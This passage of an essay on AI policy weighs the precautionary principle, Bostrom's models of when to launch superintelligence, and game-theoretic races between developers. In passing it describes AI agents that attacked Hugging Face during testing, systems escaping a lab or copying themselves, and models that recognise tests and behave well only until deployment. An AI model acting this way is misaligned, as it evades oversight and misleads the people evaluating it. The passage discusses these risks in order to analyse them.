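The other part of proportionality is efficiency, an idea similar to the Rio Declaration's "cost-effective measures." If stopping only the largest training runs would protect people just as well as stopping all AI research, governments should choose the narrower halt. If strict security and outside testing would protect people equally well, there is no case for a halt. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution as a matter of degree and as a flexible tool rather than a formula. In that case, it is more useful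 to ask how much precaution AI calls for, and of which kind, than whether to be precautionary.

Some philosophers think the problem is more basic. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational decision-making. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* disputes three of the premises in his proof, and Peterson defends it in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017). Both accept that the proof is logically valid, so they disagree about what rationality requires. Governments cannot reasonably wait for them to settle that.

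If training and halting could both end in ruin, a government can still ask which is more likely to do so, and it doesn't need exact numbers to answer. Someone may not know whether a mountain route has a 1% or a 10% chance of killing them, but still know that it is more dangerous than the valley road. A supporter of a halt would have to show that it makes extinction or permanent loss of control clearly less likely, even after allowing for cheating and for disasters that AI might have prevented. An opponent could win the argument by showing that the halt would merely move dangerous research somewhere less careful.

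### Who has to prove what?

If nobody can prove that frontier AI is safe or that it is dangerous, whether to halt research may depend on who has the burden of proof. Ethics Unwrapped calls this the most controversial part of the precautionary principle. Regulators who want to stop a company from building a plant near a fragile environment ordinarily have to show that the plant is dangerous, but the Wingspread Statement would make the company show that it is safe.

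One argument for shifting the burden of proof is that mistakes have unequal consequences. Criminal courts make the prosecution prove guilt because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Price thinks that wrongly dismissing a catastrophic danger is much worse than wrongly worrying about one, so anyone who dismisses worries about AI needs a very strong case. Taleb and colleagues put the burden on whoever proposes an action that might cause ruin.

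Another argument for placing the burden of proof on the people who create a danger is that they usually know most about it. Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice made this point in a 1995 dissent in a case about French nuclear tests. It applies well to AI, since only developers have complete access to their models and to records of how the models behave in training. If regulators had to prove danger, developers would also have a reason not to look for it.

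Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply this argument to AI. They want governments to keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential adverse effects, including any threat to human existence. Nobody fully understands even the models already in use, so applying this standard literally would ban new frontier products indefinitely. Governments could instead require sufficient assurance, as regulators do with medicines. The proposal covers only the sale of AI products, so it wouldn't prevent harm during testing.

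The standard of proof matters at least as much as who bears the burden. Developers could fairly often show that a new model is probably no more dangerous than the previous one, but they couldn't rule out catastrophe, so requiring them to do so would amount to a halt. It would be more honest for people who want a halt to argue for it openly than to ask for a proof they know no one can give.

### Does international law require precaution?

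Druzin and colleagues also argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI because of the danger of extinction. They claim that precaution has become a general principle of international law. It began in environmental treaties, but governments and courts have extended it to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. Leading experts warn that AI may cause serious and irreversible damage, the kind of threat that triggers the Rio Declaration's version of the principle, so they conclude that governments can't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing.

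To turn this into a duty, Druzin and colleagues draw on rulings about due diligence, the care a government must take to prevent harm. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that governments sponsoring deep-seabed mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. In 2024 the tribunal said that governments must apply the precautionary approach when dealing with marine pollution from greenhouse gases. Druzin and colleagues also argue that the right to life, which human rights treaties protect, obliges governments to take active steps against threats to life. This argument has a practical advantage because human rights courts already hear complaints, and it might be hard to find another international court with the power to hear one about AI and precaution.

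Even if every step is right, the duty Druzin and colleagues derive is to regulate, take care and cooperate with other countries. A government could fulfill it with licensing, inspections and shared safety research. Druzin and colleagues also cite Sunstein's defense of precaution against catastrophes to answer those who say the benefits of AI outweigh a speculative danger. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2005) did propose an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks without known probabilities, and called maximin appealing whenever uncertainty is present. But he has since become more cautious about maximin. In *Maximin* he says the rule is generally not a good idea for regulatory policy, and in his 2024 essay he gives a lot of weight to the benefits it might sacrifice.

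The legal status of precaution is also less certain than their argument requires. It is strongest in the European Union, where courts treat precaution as a general principle of law and have applied it to health and consumer safety as well as the environment. In a 2016 case about electronic cigarettes, the EU's Court of Justice said that legislators had to act once they knew of serious scientific information about possible risks from a relatively new product. Outside the EU, the sea tribunal spoke in its 2011 opinion only of a "trend" toward making precaution part of customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted in 2006 that no international court had yet authoritatively recognized it as general or customary law. Some legal scholars accept that it is general international law but think it applies only to the environment,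 which would probably exclude AI.

Making developers prove safety has even less support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the two countries' agreement but did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that this use of the principle hasn't yet received sufficient international support. A few treaties do reverse the burden for particular activities. Under a 1992 convention on the northeast Atlantic, countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that it would not endanger human health or marine life. A treaty on AI could include a similar clause if governments agreed to it.

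The law is more useful to a government that has already decided to act. In 2001 the WTO's appeals body ruled that a country making health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists rather than the majority. A country that restricted imports of frontier AI products could cite that ruling in its defense if a trading partner complained, even though experts disagree about the danger. It would still have to follow the text of the trade agreements, because the appeals body said in an earlier case that precaution doesn't override them.

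The Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted in 2024, requires the countries that join to assess whether they need "a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The requirement does not cover the training of models, and a government can meet it by making the assessment and deciding against a ban.

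## What would delay cost, and what could it buy?

A government that wants proportionate precautions needs some idea of what it would lose and gain by delaying frontier AI. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and the main loss is that some of them might have lived if a superintelligence had found cures sooner. The main gain is that researchers could use the delay to make a catastrophe less likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make extinction through AI a serious topic, compares the two in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He likens building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease, rather than to Russian roulette.

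### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He counts only the interests of people alive today, measured by their remaining life expectancy. He estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

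Suppose that a launch kills everyone immediately with probability x and otherwise succeeds. Life expectancy is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If a successful AI launch gave people 1,400 more years of life, even a launch with a 95% chance of killing everyone would be an improvement by this measure, because it would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 70. The highest acceptable risk depends on how long people would live after a success. If they got 60 more years instead of 1,400, it would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

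A table in the paper lists such limits under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk", but Bostrom has since said that the model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that, under the stated assumptions, developing the AI raises life expectancy at risks below that level. Most people don't value their lives by life expectancy alone. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails, although it leaves their life expectancy unchanged.

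He also notes that x could stand for the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. The formula then slightly favors a launch certain to kill 97 people in 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each, which almost anyone would find monstrous. Bostrom has replied that deliberately killing some people may be different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers are the same. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that life expectancy alone can't determine whether to launch.

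### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out a pause. To include one, let p be the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and suppose that safety research reduces p at a constant rate k. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before a launch and m1 the much lower rate after a successful one. Waiting a little longer has three effects, given here per year of waiting and measured in 1,400-year lives:

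- The risk falls by kp, so people gain that many more long lives on average.
- They get another year of ordinary life, which is 1/1,400 of a long life, or m1.
- A fraction m0 of them die before the launch, and each loses a long life that they would have had with probability 1 − p.

Waiting pays as long as the two gains exceed the loss:

kp + m1 > m0(1 − p)

which is the same as

p > (m0 − m1)/(k + m0)

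Take a starting risk of 50% and research that cuts the risk by 10% a year, so that k is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. With m0 = 1/40 and m1 = 1/1,400, the threshold is 18.6%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. The appendix to Bostrom's paper gives the best waiting time as

(1/k) × ln[p0(m0 + k)/(m0 − m1)]

where p0 is the starting risk, and this also comes to 9.4 years. About 21% of the people alive today would die during the wait, but average life expectancy would still rise from 700 years with an immediate launch to about 910.

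The best wait can be short whether research is fast or slow. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, the best wait is less than two years because the work is soon done. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting is worthwhile only when the risk is above 69%. The starting risk is lower than that, so launching immediately is best in the model. Bostrom finds that long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and research is slow but not hopeless.

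The model exaggerates how many people would die during a short pause. Its constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of the population, or about 200 million people, die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the population. The actual rate is lower because most people alive today are far from old age, whereas the model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year. With 0.76% in place of 2.5%, the same formula puts the launch after 20 years, at about 6% risk. This is somewhat too long, since today's population would age during the wait and its death rate would rise. But for a government that accepts everything else in the model, 9.4 years is clearly too short.

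Even an enormous benefit doesn't justify unlimited haste. If success gave people a million years instead of 1,400, the threshold would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Once the benefit is very large, the decision depends on the chance of living to enjoy it, which a short delay can improve. Reducing the benefit has a larger effect. If success gave people 60 years, the threshold would fall to 6.4% and the wait would be nearly 20 years.

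Bostrom also tries discounting, which counts later years of life for less than earlier ones. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the launch in this example comes after 11 years, at a risk of 15%. If each year after a successful launch is also twice as good as a year now, the launch comes after a little under seven years, at a risk of 25%. Allowing for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives makes the wait longer again.

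### Whose interests count

These results depend on counting only people who are already alive. Suppose instead that a government cares only about whether humanity survives, because it values all the generations that could follow. Ordinary deaths during a pause then don't count as a cost, since humanity survives them. The cost of waiting is the chance that something else, such as an engineered plague, wipes everyone out first. Nobody knows how large this chance is. For illustration, take 0.1% a year, and assume that a successful superintelligence would reduce it to zero. The threshold becomes

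0.001/(k + 0.001)

If research cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, this threshold is about 0.9%, and a risk that starts at 50% takes about 38 years to fall that far. Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarizes, weighs the same two risks against each other.

| Yearly fall in the risk, starting from 50% | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years |
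| 5% | 8.8 years | 64 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |

If safety research is very productive, it makes little difference whose interests the government counts. If research is slow, the choice is between launching now and waiting more than a century.

In the 10% case, humanity has about an 81% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch if it waits 9.4 years, and a 95% chance if it waits 38 years. But at Bostrom's death rate, only 39% of the people alive today would still be alive after 38 years, and today's population would have an average life expectancy of about 565 years instead of 910. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait nearly 20 years, which would cut the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to about 6%.

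The survival calculation also has weak points. Raising the assumed background risk from 0.1% to 1% a year shortens the 38 years to 17, and lowering it to 0.01% lengthens them to 60. If superintelligence did nothing to reduce other dangers, a government that cared only about survival would have no reason to launch it. The background risk may also depend on how fast technology advances. According to Bostrom, a 2020 model by Aschenbrenner suggests that faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening the period in which people can build doomsday weapons but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

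Most of Bostrom's critics attack his choice to count only existing people. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, objects that Bostrom explores the consequences of one narrow view and leaves future generations for a later paper, so he can disown the reckless conclusions as mere calculations. Haggstrom also doubts that the model represents living people. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000.

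Jan Kulveit made a similar point in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that existing people want more than years of healthy life, such as for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Kulveit thinks the surgery analogy hides this, because a patient decides for herself whether to have an operation, while in the model the decision belongs to a planner who looks only at life-years. Bostrom answered that a patient can use an analysis of the trade-offs and still make her own decision. He doesn't claim that counting only existing people is the right view, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible one. He also argues that caring about family can favor either delay or speed, since people who want more time for their grandchildren may also have parents who can't wait.

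In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka objected that, by this reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If one of them had done so and lost, nobody would be alive now. He pointed to rules on climate change and nuclear waste as evidence that governments do care about people who aren't born yet. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on these than on amenities for the present population. Both observations are true, and they suggest that most people hold an intermediate view. A government that gives even modest weight to future people should wait longer than Bostrom's basic model implies, but not necessarily as long as the survival calculation does.

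People alive today also have conflicting interests. If the risk starts at the same level and falls by the same 10% a year, someone who can expect to live another ten years does best with a launch in about four months, when the risk is 48%, while someone with 60 years left does best by waiting nearly 13 years. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should hurry more.

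That argument assumes the worst off would get the cures. In the model, a launch leads either to death for everyone or to long life for everyone. A participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out a third possibility, in which an AI obeys a few powerful people and everyone else lives in permanent servitude. Poor people would have the most to lose in that case, and a government that fears it has a reason to delay apart from the risk of extinction.

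Haggstrom thinks the people who bear the risk should have a say. He admits that requiring everybody's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Nobody has a practical way to obtain that, and a majority can't consent on behalf of a minority or of people who don't exist yet. But developers who launch a superintelligence without asking anyone have a much weaker justification than a surgeon whose patient has signed a consent form.

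### When a pause would help most

The pace of safety research will probably vary. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study it directly instead of guessing from weaker models. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pace from before the system was ready, and very slow progress after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. In some of his scenarios, speeding up development is worthwhile because the burst of safety progress then starts sooner.

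This is nearly the opposite of Irving's proposal to pause now. It makes sense only if the system does no serious harm before launch, and in Bostrom's models the catastrophe can happen only at launch. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. If a much more capable system could escape a laboratory in the same way, the period in which researchers learn fastest would also be dangerous, and developers would have rushed to reach it.

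The calculations so far have also assumed that the starting risk is known, but Bostrom's most elaborate model does not. In this model, the true risk when the system becomes available is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the decision-maker initially considers all seven values equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the probability that it fails a test equals its risk at that moment. After each test, the decision-maker updates the seven probabilities using Bayes' rule and chooses whether to launch or wait.

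The average of the seven values is 50%. It falls to about 20% if the system passes the first test, because the riskier values become less likely, and rises to about 80% if the system fails. Bostrom finds that a policy that responds to such results does better in every scenario than the best launch date fixed in advance, because it allows an early launch when the system keeps passing and delays the launch when it keeps failing. The gain comes mainly from less waiting in some scenarios and from a lower risk at launch in others.

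For a government, this is an argument for pausing until specified evidence arrives, rather than until a fixed date or indefinitely. But the result depends on systems behaving the same way in tests as they would after launch. If a dangerous system recognizes a test and behaves well until it is over, it passes as often as a safe one, so the average risk estimate should stay at 50% however many tests it passes. A decision-maker who didn't know the system was doing this would lower the estimate to 20% after the first pass and launch too early. Even when systems don't disguise their behavior, Bostrom says, results like these can separate terrible systems from the rest but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The tests are also useless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

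### How much safety does a month buy?

All these waiting times depend on k, the rate at which research reduces the risk, and nobody has measured it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model around this unknown rate. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of a catastrophe below a ceiling of about 1%, and also to delay no stage of development by more than a year, so that a rival can't take the lead. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control, whether or not anyone dies.

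Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. At full speed, it takes 18 months to go from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at nearly every mental task, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If a developer puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep the danger under the ceiling within the permitted delay.

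Gan then looks for a policy that works when research is barely productive enough. A developer first uses all its computing power for safety, then does the development it would have done at full speed. In his scenario the available computing power quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can do that work with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the spare ones for more safety work. A version of this policy reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of safety work at the start is enough to keep both promises, and customers lose only about 4%.

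These results are for one scenario, whose inputs are judgments by a group that considers AI very dangerous. The cost includes services to customers but not the deaths of people waiting for a cure. Even so, the model is useful for designing a pause. In the model, a pause adds no protection if the developer's computers only serve customers, so the developer has to spend the time on safety research. Much of the modeled benefit comes from growth in computing power during the delay, so adding a moratorium on data centers to a pause could leave researchers with less computing power.

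Gan also distinguishes the danger of running a model from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause stops the danger from training while it lasts, but the danger from running models continues for as long as people use the existing ones. Slowing development therefore adds months of exposure to that danger, and it makes people safer only if researchers learn enough in those months to outweigh the added risk.

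### Growth against extinction

Bostrom measures the benefits of AI in years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones also considers higher incomes. In Bostrom's summary of that paper, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has the same chance of causing extinction every year. How long the AI should run depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer.

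A simple version with round numbers shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that the planner compares only the lives people lead after it is switched off. Set today's income c at 1, and let the value of a person's life in a year be 6 + ln c. The 6 means that people value a year of life at six times what they spend in it. The logarithm means that each doubling of income is worth the same as the one before. Another year of AI then adds 0.1 to the value of life, and it costs a 1% chance of losing all of that value. The planner should continue until

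0.1 = 0.01 × (6 + ln c)

This gives ln c = 4, which takes 40 years to reach. By then, incomes are about 55 times as high, and the chance that everyone has died is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

Now let extra income lose its value faster, so that life is worth 7 − 1/c. The value today is still 6, but no income can raise it above 7. Another year of AI adds only 0.1/c, so the planner should stop when

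0.1/c = 0.01 × (7 − 1/c)

The solution is c = 11/7, which takes only about four and a half years to reach. Incomes are then 57% higher, and the planner has accepted a 4% risk of extinction instead of 33%. The AI is the same in both cases. A rich country whose citizens would gain little from more wealth therefore has a weaker reason to take the risk than a poor one, although extinction would kill everyone in both countries.

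According to the same summary, the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces death rates. Extra years of life keep their value much better than extra income does as people become rich, at least if people stay healthy. The planner is then weighing lives lost against lives saved. For example, under the simple test for launching now or never, a treatment that doubled everyone's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80 would justify a risk of up to 50%.

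This suggests that the case for hurrying depends more on medicine than on growth, and some of the medicine may not require superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against aging would make much longer delays worthwhile. If people were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years does now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap in a calculation driven by deaths from aging. A halt that covered only the largest models would still let biologists pursue such treatments with the AI they already have.

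The risk in Jones's basic model is also the same every year, so nobody gains anything by waiting to switch the AI on. A pause only postpones both the growth and the danger unless safety improves in the meantime. Bostrom notes that Houlden extended the model in 2024 so that a pause or more spending can improve safety.

### Keeping the choice open

A delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the technology safer, because people may learn in the meantime how dangerous it is. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this for irreversible changes to the environment. Once a dam floods a valley, nobody can restore it if they later discover what it was worth, but if they leave the valley alone, they can still build the dam next year. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more, and unlike maximin, it doesn't require them to focus on the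 worst case.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to launch a technology that would bring a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 200 if it is dangerous, and there is a 30% chance that it is dangerous. Launching it now has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, which looks worthwhile. But if waiting a year reduces the benefit to 90 and reveals whether the technology is dangerous, the government will launch it only if it is safe, and the expected value is 0.7 × 90 = 63.

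If researchers learn nothing during the year, waiting and then launching is worth only 63 − 60 = 3, so launching now is better. Waiting is better if research would expose a dangerous technology more than about 12% of the time, assuming that it never makes a safe one look dangerous. A modest chance of learning something important can therefore justify a short delay. The requirement becomes harder to meet with every year of waiting, and a second year is worthwhile only if researchers expect to learn something they didn't learn in the first.

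Option value can also count against a halt. People who die during a halt can't benefit from a cure that arrives later, and a country that gives up a technological lead may not regain it. A badly designed pause might be hard to lift. But extinction would close off every later choice, so if the chance of it is substantial, waiting has more option value than launching.

The example assumes that people can learn about the danger without using the technology, but often they can't. The sepsis program's failure, for instance, came to light only because hospitals tried it. Acemoglu and Lensman's 2024 model of slow adoption includes this kind of learning. Gan lists it among studies of how society should adopt a technology while learning about its harms.

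Slow adoption has a clear advantage if the technology in the example can spread through 100 equal industries, each of which gains 1 if it is safe and loses 2 if it is dangerous. Five industries could adopt it now while the others wait a year. If it is safe, the total gain is 5 + 95 × 0.9 = 90.5. If it is dangerous, the loss is 10 instead of 200. The expected value is 0.7 × 90.5 − 0.3 × 10, or about 60, compared with 10 from adopting it everywhere at once and 63 from a perfect laboratory test. But if the harms appear only in use, banning it in every industry would prevent anyone from learning whether it is safe.

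Gan also cites a 2026 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo on regulators who don't know how they will learn about a technology's dangers. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit that adapts to new information gives the best worst-case guarantee. This policy is closer to the speed limits in the draft SAFE AI Act than to a halt.

Slow adoption works only if the harm stays within the first five industries, appears before the others join, and stops when those five give the technology up. Unreliable medical advice and biased hiring programs mostly meet these conditions. A model that could copy itself to other computers, or that behaved well until it was in use everywhere, would not meet them. In those cases the trial could cause the catastrophe or give the other 95 industries false confidence.

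How much a government can learn during a pause therefore depends on what it stops. A ban on using AI would end the learning that comes from use. During a pause on training frontier models, hospitals and companies could still find faults in the models they already have, and researchers could still study those models, but this work wouldn't show how a more capable model behaves.

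## Why is it hard for rivals to agree on restraint?

Several companies and at least two governments can advance frontier AI, and none of them controls the others. No single one of them can therefore set the launch date, though calculations of the best date assume that someone can. If one developer waits, a rival may overtake it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when rivals can all hold back.

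### How belief about the danger changes the game

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes a game for two players, who could be companies or countries. Each player either builds a powerful AI, at a cost of 1, or holds back. If only one builds, it takes everything the other owns, which is worth 10. If both build, neither can take anything. But if either builds, the AI may destroy everything, and then both players lose 10.

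With a 10% chance of destruction, these are the average payoffs, with yours first in each cell:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0, 0 | −10, 7 |
| You build | 7, −10 | −2, −2 |

If the rival holds back, you get 7 by building and nothing by holding back. If the rival builds, you lose 2 by building too and 10 by holding back. Building is better for you either way, and the rival is in the same position. So both build and lose 2, although both would have lost nothing if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

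Grace works out the payoffs for a 50% chance of destruction:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| You build | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now you want to do whatever the rival does. If it builds, you still lose less by building, but if it holds back, building would leave you 1 worse off. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a hare, but will go after a hare if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts.

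With these stakes, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of destruction is below 45%, and a stag hunt when it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, building is a mistake even if the rival builds. The players act on what they believe about the danger, so a change in that belief can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt even if the technology and the rival stay the same.

In a stag hunt you also have to judge the rival. Let p be the chance of destruction and q the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back gives you −10(1 − q) on average, and building gives you (9 − 20p)q − (1 + 10p)(1 − q). Holding back is better when

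q > (9 − 10p)/(10p)

| Chance of destruction, as you see it | How sure of the rival you must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 80% |
| 60% | more than 50% |
| 75% | more than 20% |

Uncertainty about the danger and uncertainty about the rival make each other worse. Suppose a government puts the danger at 60%, and so should hold back only if it thinks the rival probably will too. The rival decides based on its own estimate of the danger, and if that is below 45%, it builds whatever the government does. If the government thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival's estimate is that low, it can put the chance of the rival holding back at 40% at most. It therefore builds, even though it thinks this will probably destroy everything. The rival may also have put the danger at 60%, and be building only because it has the same doubts about the government.

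Grace says the numbers are made up, and in them extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If destruction counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, holding back alongside a trustworthy rival becomes the better choice once the danger exceeds about 8%, instead of 45%. But against a rival that is certain to build, the threshold stays at 90% however large that loss is. You face the same chance of destruction whether you join in or not, so its severity doesn't affect which choice is better. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can, on this reasoning. In that model, a catastrophe that would hit every player equally gives none of them a reason to wait.

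The cancellation only works if a second builder adds no danger. Suppose one builder creates a 50% chance of destruction and two create a 55% chance. If destruction costs 100, you lose 56 on average by joining the race and 55 by staying out, so staying out is slightly better. Carlsmith (2026) argues similarly in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that a second racer can add to the danger, because one side's safety methods may fail where the other's work. Restraint may then be the only rational choice for both.

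Grace's small game also leaves out AI's possible benefits. A government that sees no danger and expects AI to make both countries richer would rather both build it than neither. Carlsmith points out that such a player fits neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma, because it will race whatever the others do and wouldn't want everyone to slow down even if someone could enforce it. To get it to agree, negotiators would have to convince it of the danger or offer it something else in return.

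### How a race makes developers less careful

Developers also choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between n teams. Each team's ability c is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, and that AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

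Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. In return, it accepts an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

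se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. The paper's formulas for better-informed teams give these results for the same µ and e:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
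|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because the leading team can use it to work out how little safety it needs to give up to stay ahead. If that team leads the runner-up by ∆ and the enmity between teams is e, it can choose a safety level of up to ∆/e before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to undercut it. A team with a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1) therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With five teams, halving e to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20% when teams have no information, and from 67% to 45% when they have full information.

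Adding teams can make the race safer. When skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The teams in this model choose once, so they can't respond when a rival speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two profit-maximizing firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm's AI model gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and that safety research moves at half of racing speed. Firms that keep level with safety research then give up 5 percentage points of growth. Both are better off doing so if the chance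 of disaster while racing is constant and above 5% a year.

Each firm also has to be confident that the other won't try to get ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. When the risk is in between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do, much as in a stag hunt. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but a race remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can move.

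Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, although it reduces the danger in the 2013 model. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases an AI system can build a large lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by abandoning restraint. The results differ because developers in the 2013 model can use information about rivals only to decide how much risk to take, while those in the newer model can use it to react. Frontier developers release new AI systems every few months and watch each other closely, so the newer model is probably closer to their situation.

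There is some evidence that developers lower their standards to match a rival's. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice, reports that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to allow weaker requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. This resembles the undercutting in Armstrong and colleagues' model, although the change doesn't show that OpenAI has actually weakened its requirements.

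### One mistaken actor is enough

Restraint can fail even if nobody is competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of actors who all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is. Any one of them can take a step that is in fact harmful. If each has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of N actors takes it is

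1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten actors decide independently and each has a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty actors it is 64%. If ten actors face five such decisions in a row, the chance of at least one error is 92%. In 1859 many people could have released rabbits in Australia, but it took only one wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, to decide that a few would do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

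AI developers read the same papers and run similar tests, so their mistakes aren't independent. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one of them makes a mistake would stay at 5% no matter how many developers there were. The true figure is probably between 5% and 40%, without accounting for the money a developer can make by deciding that a step is safe.

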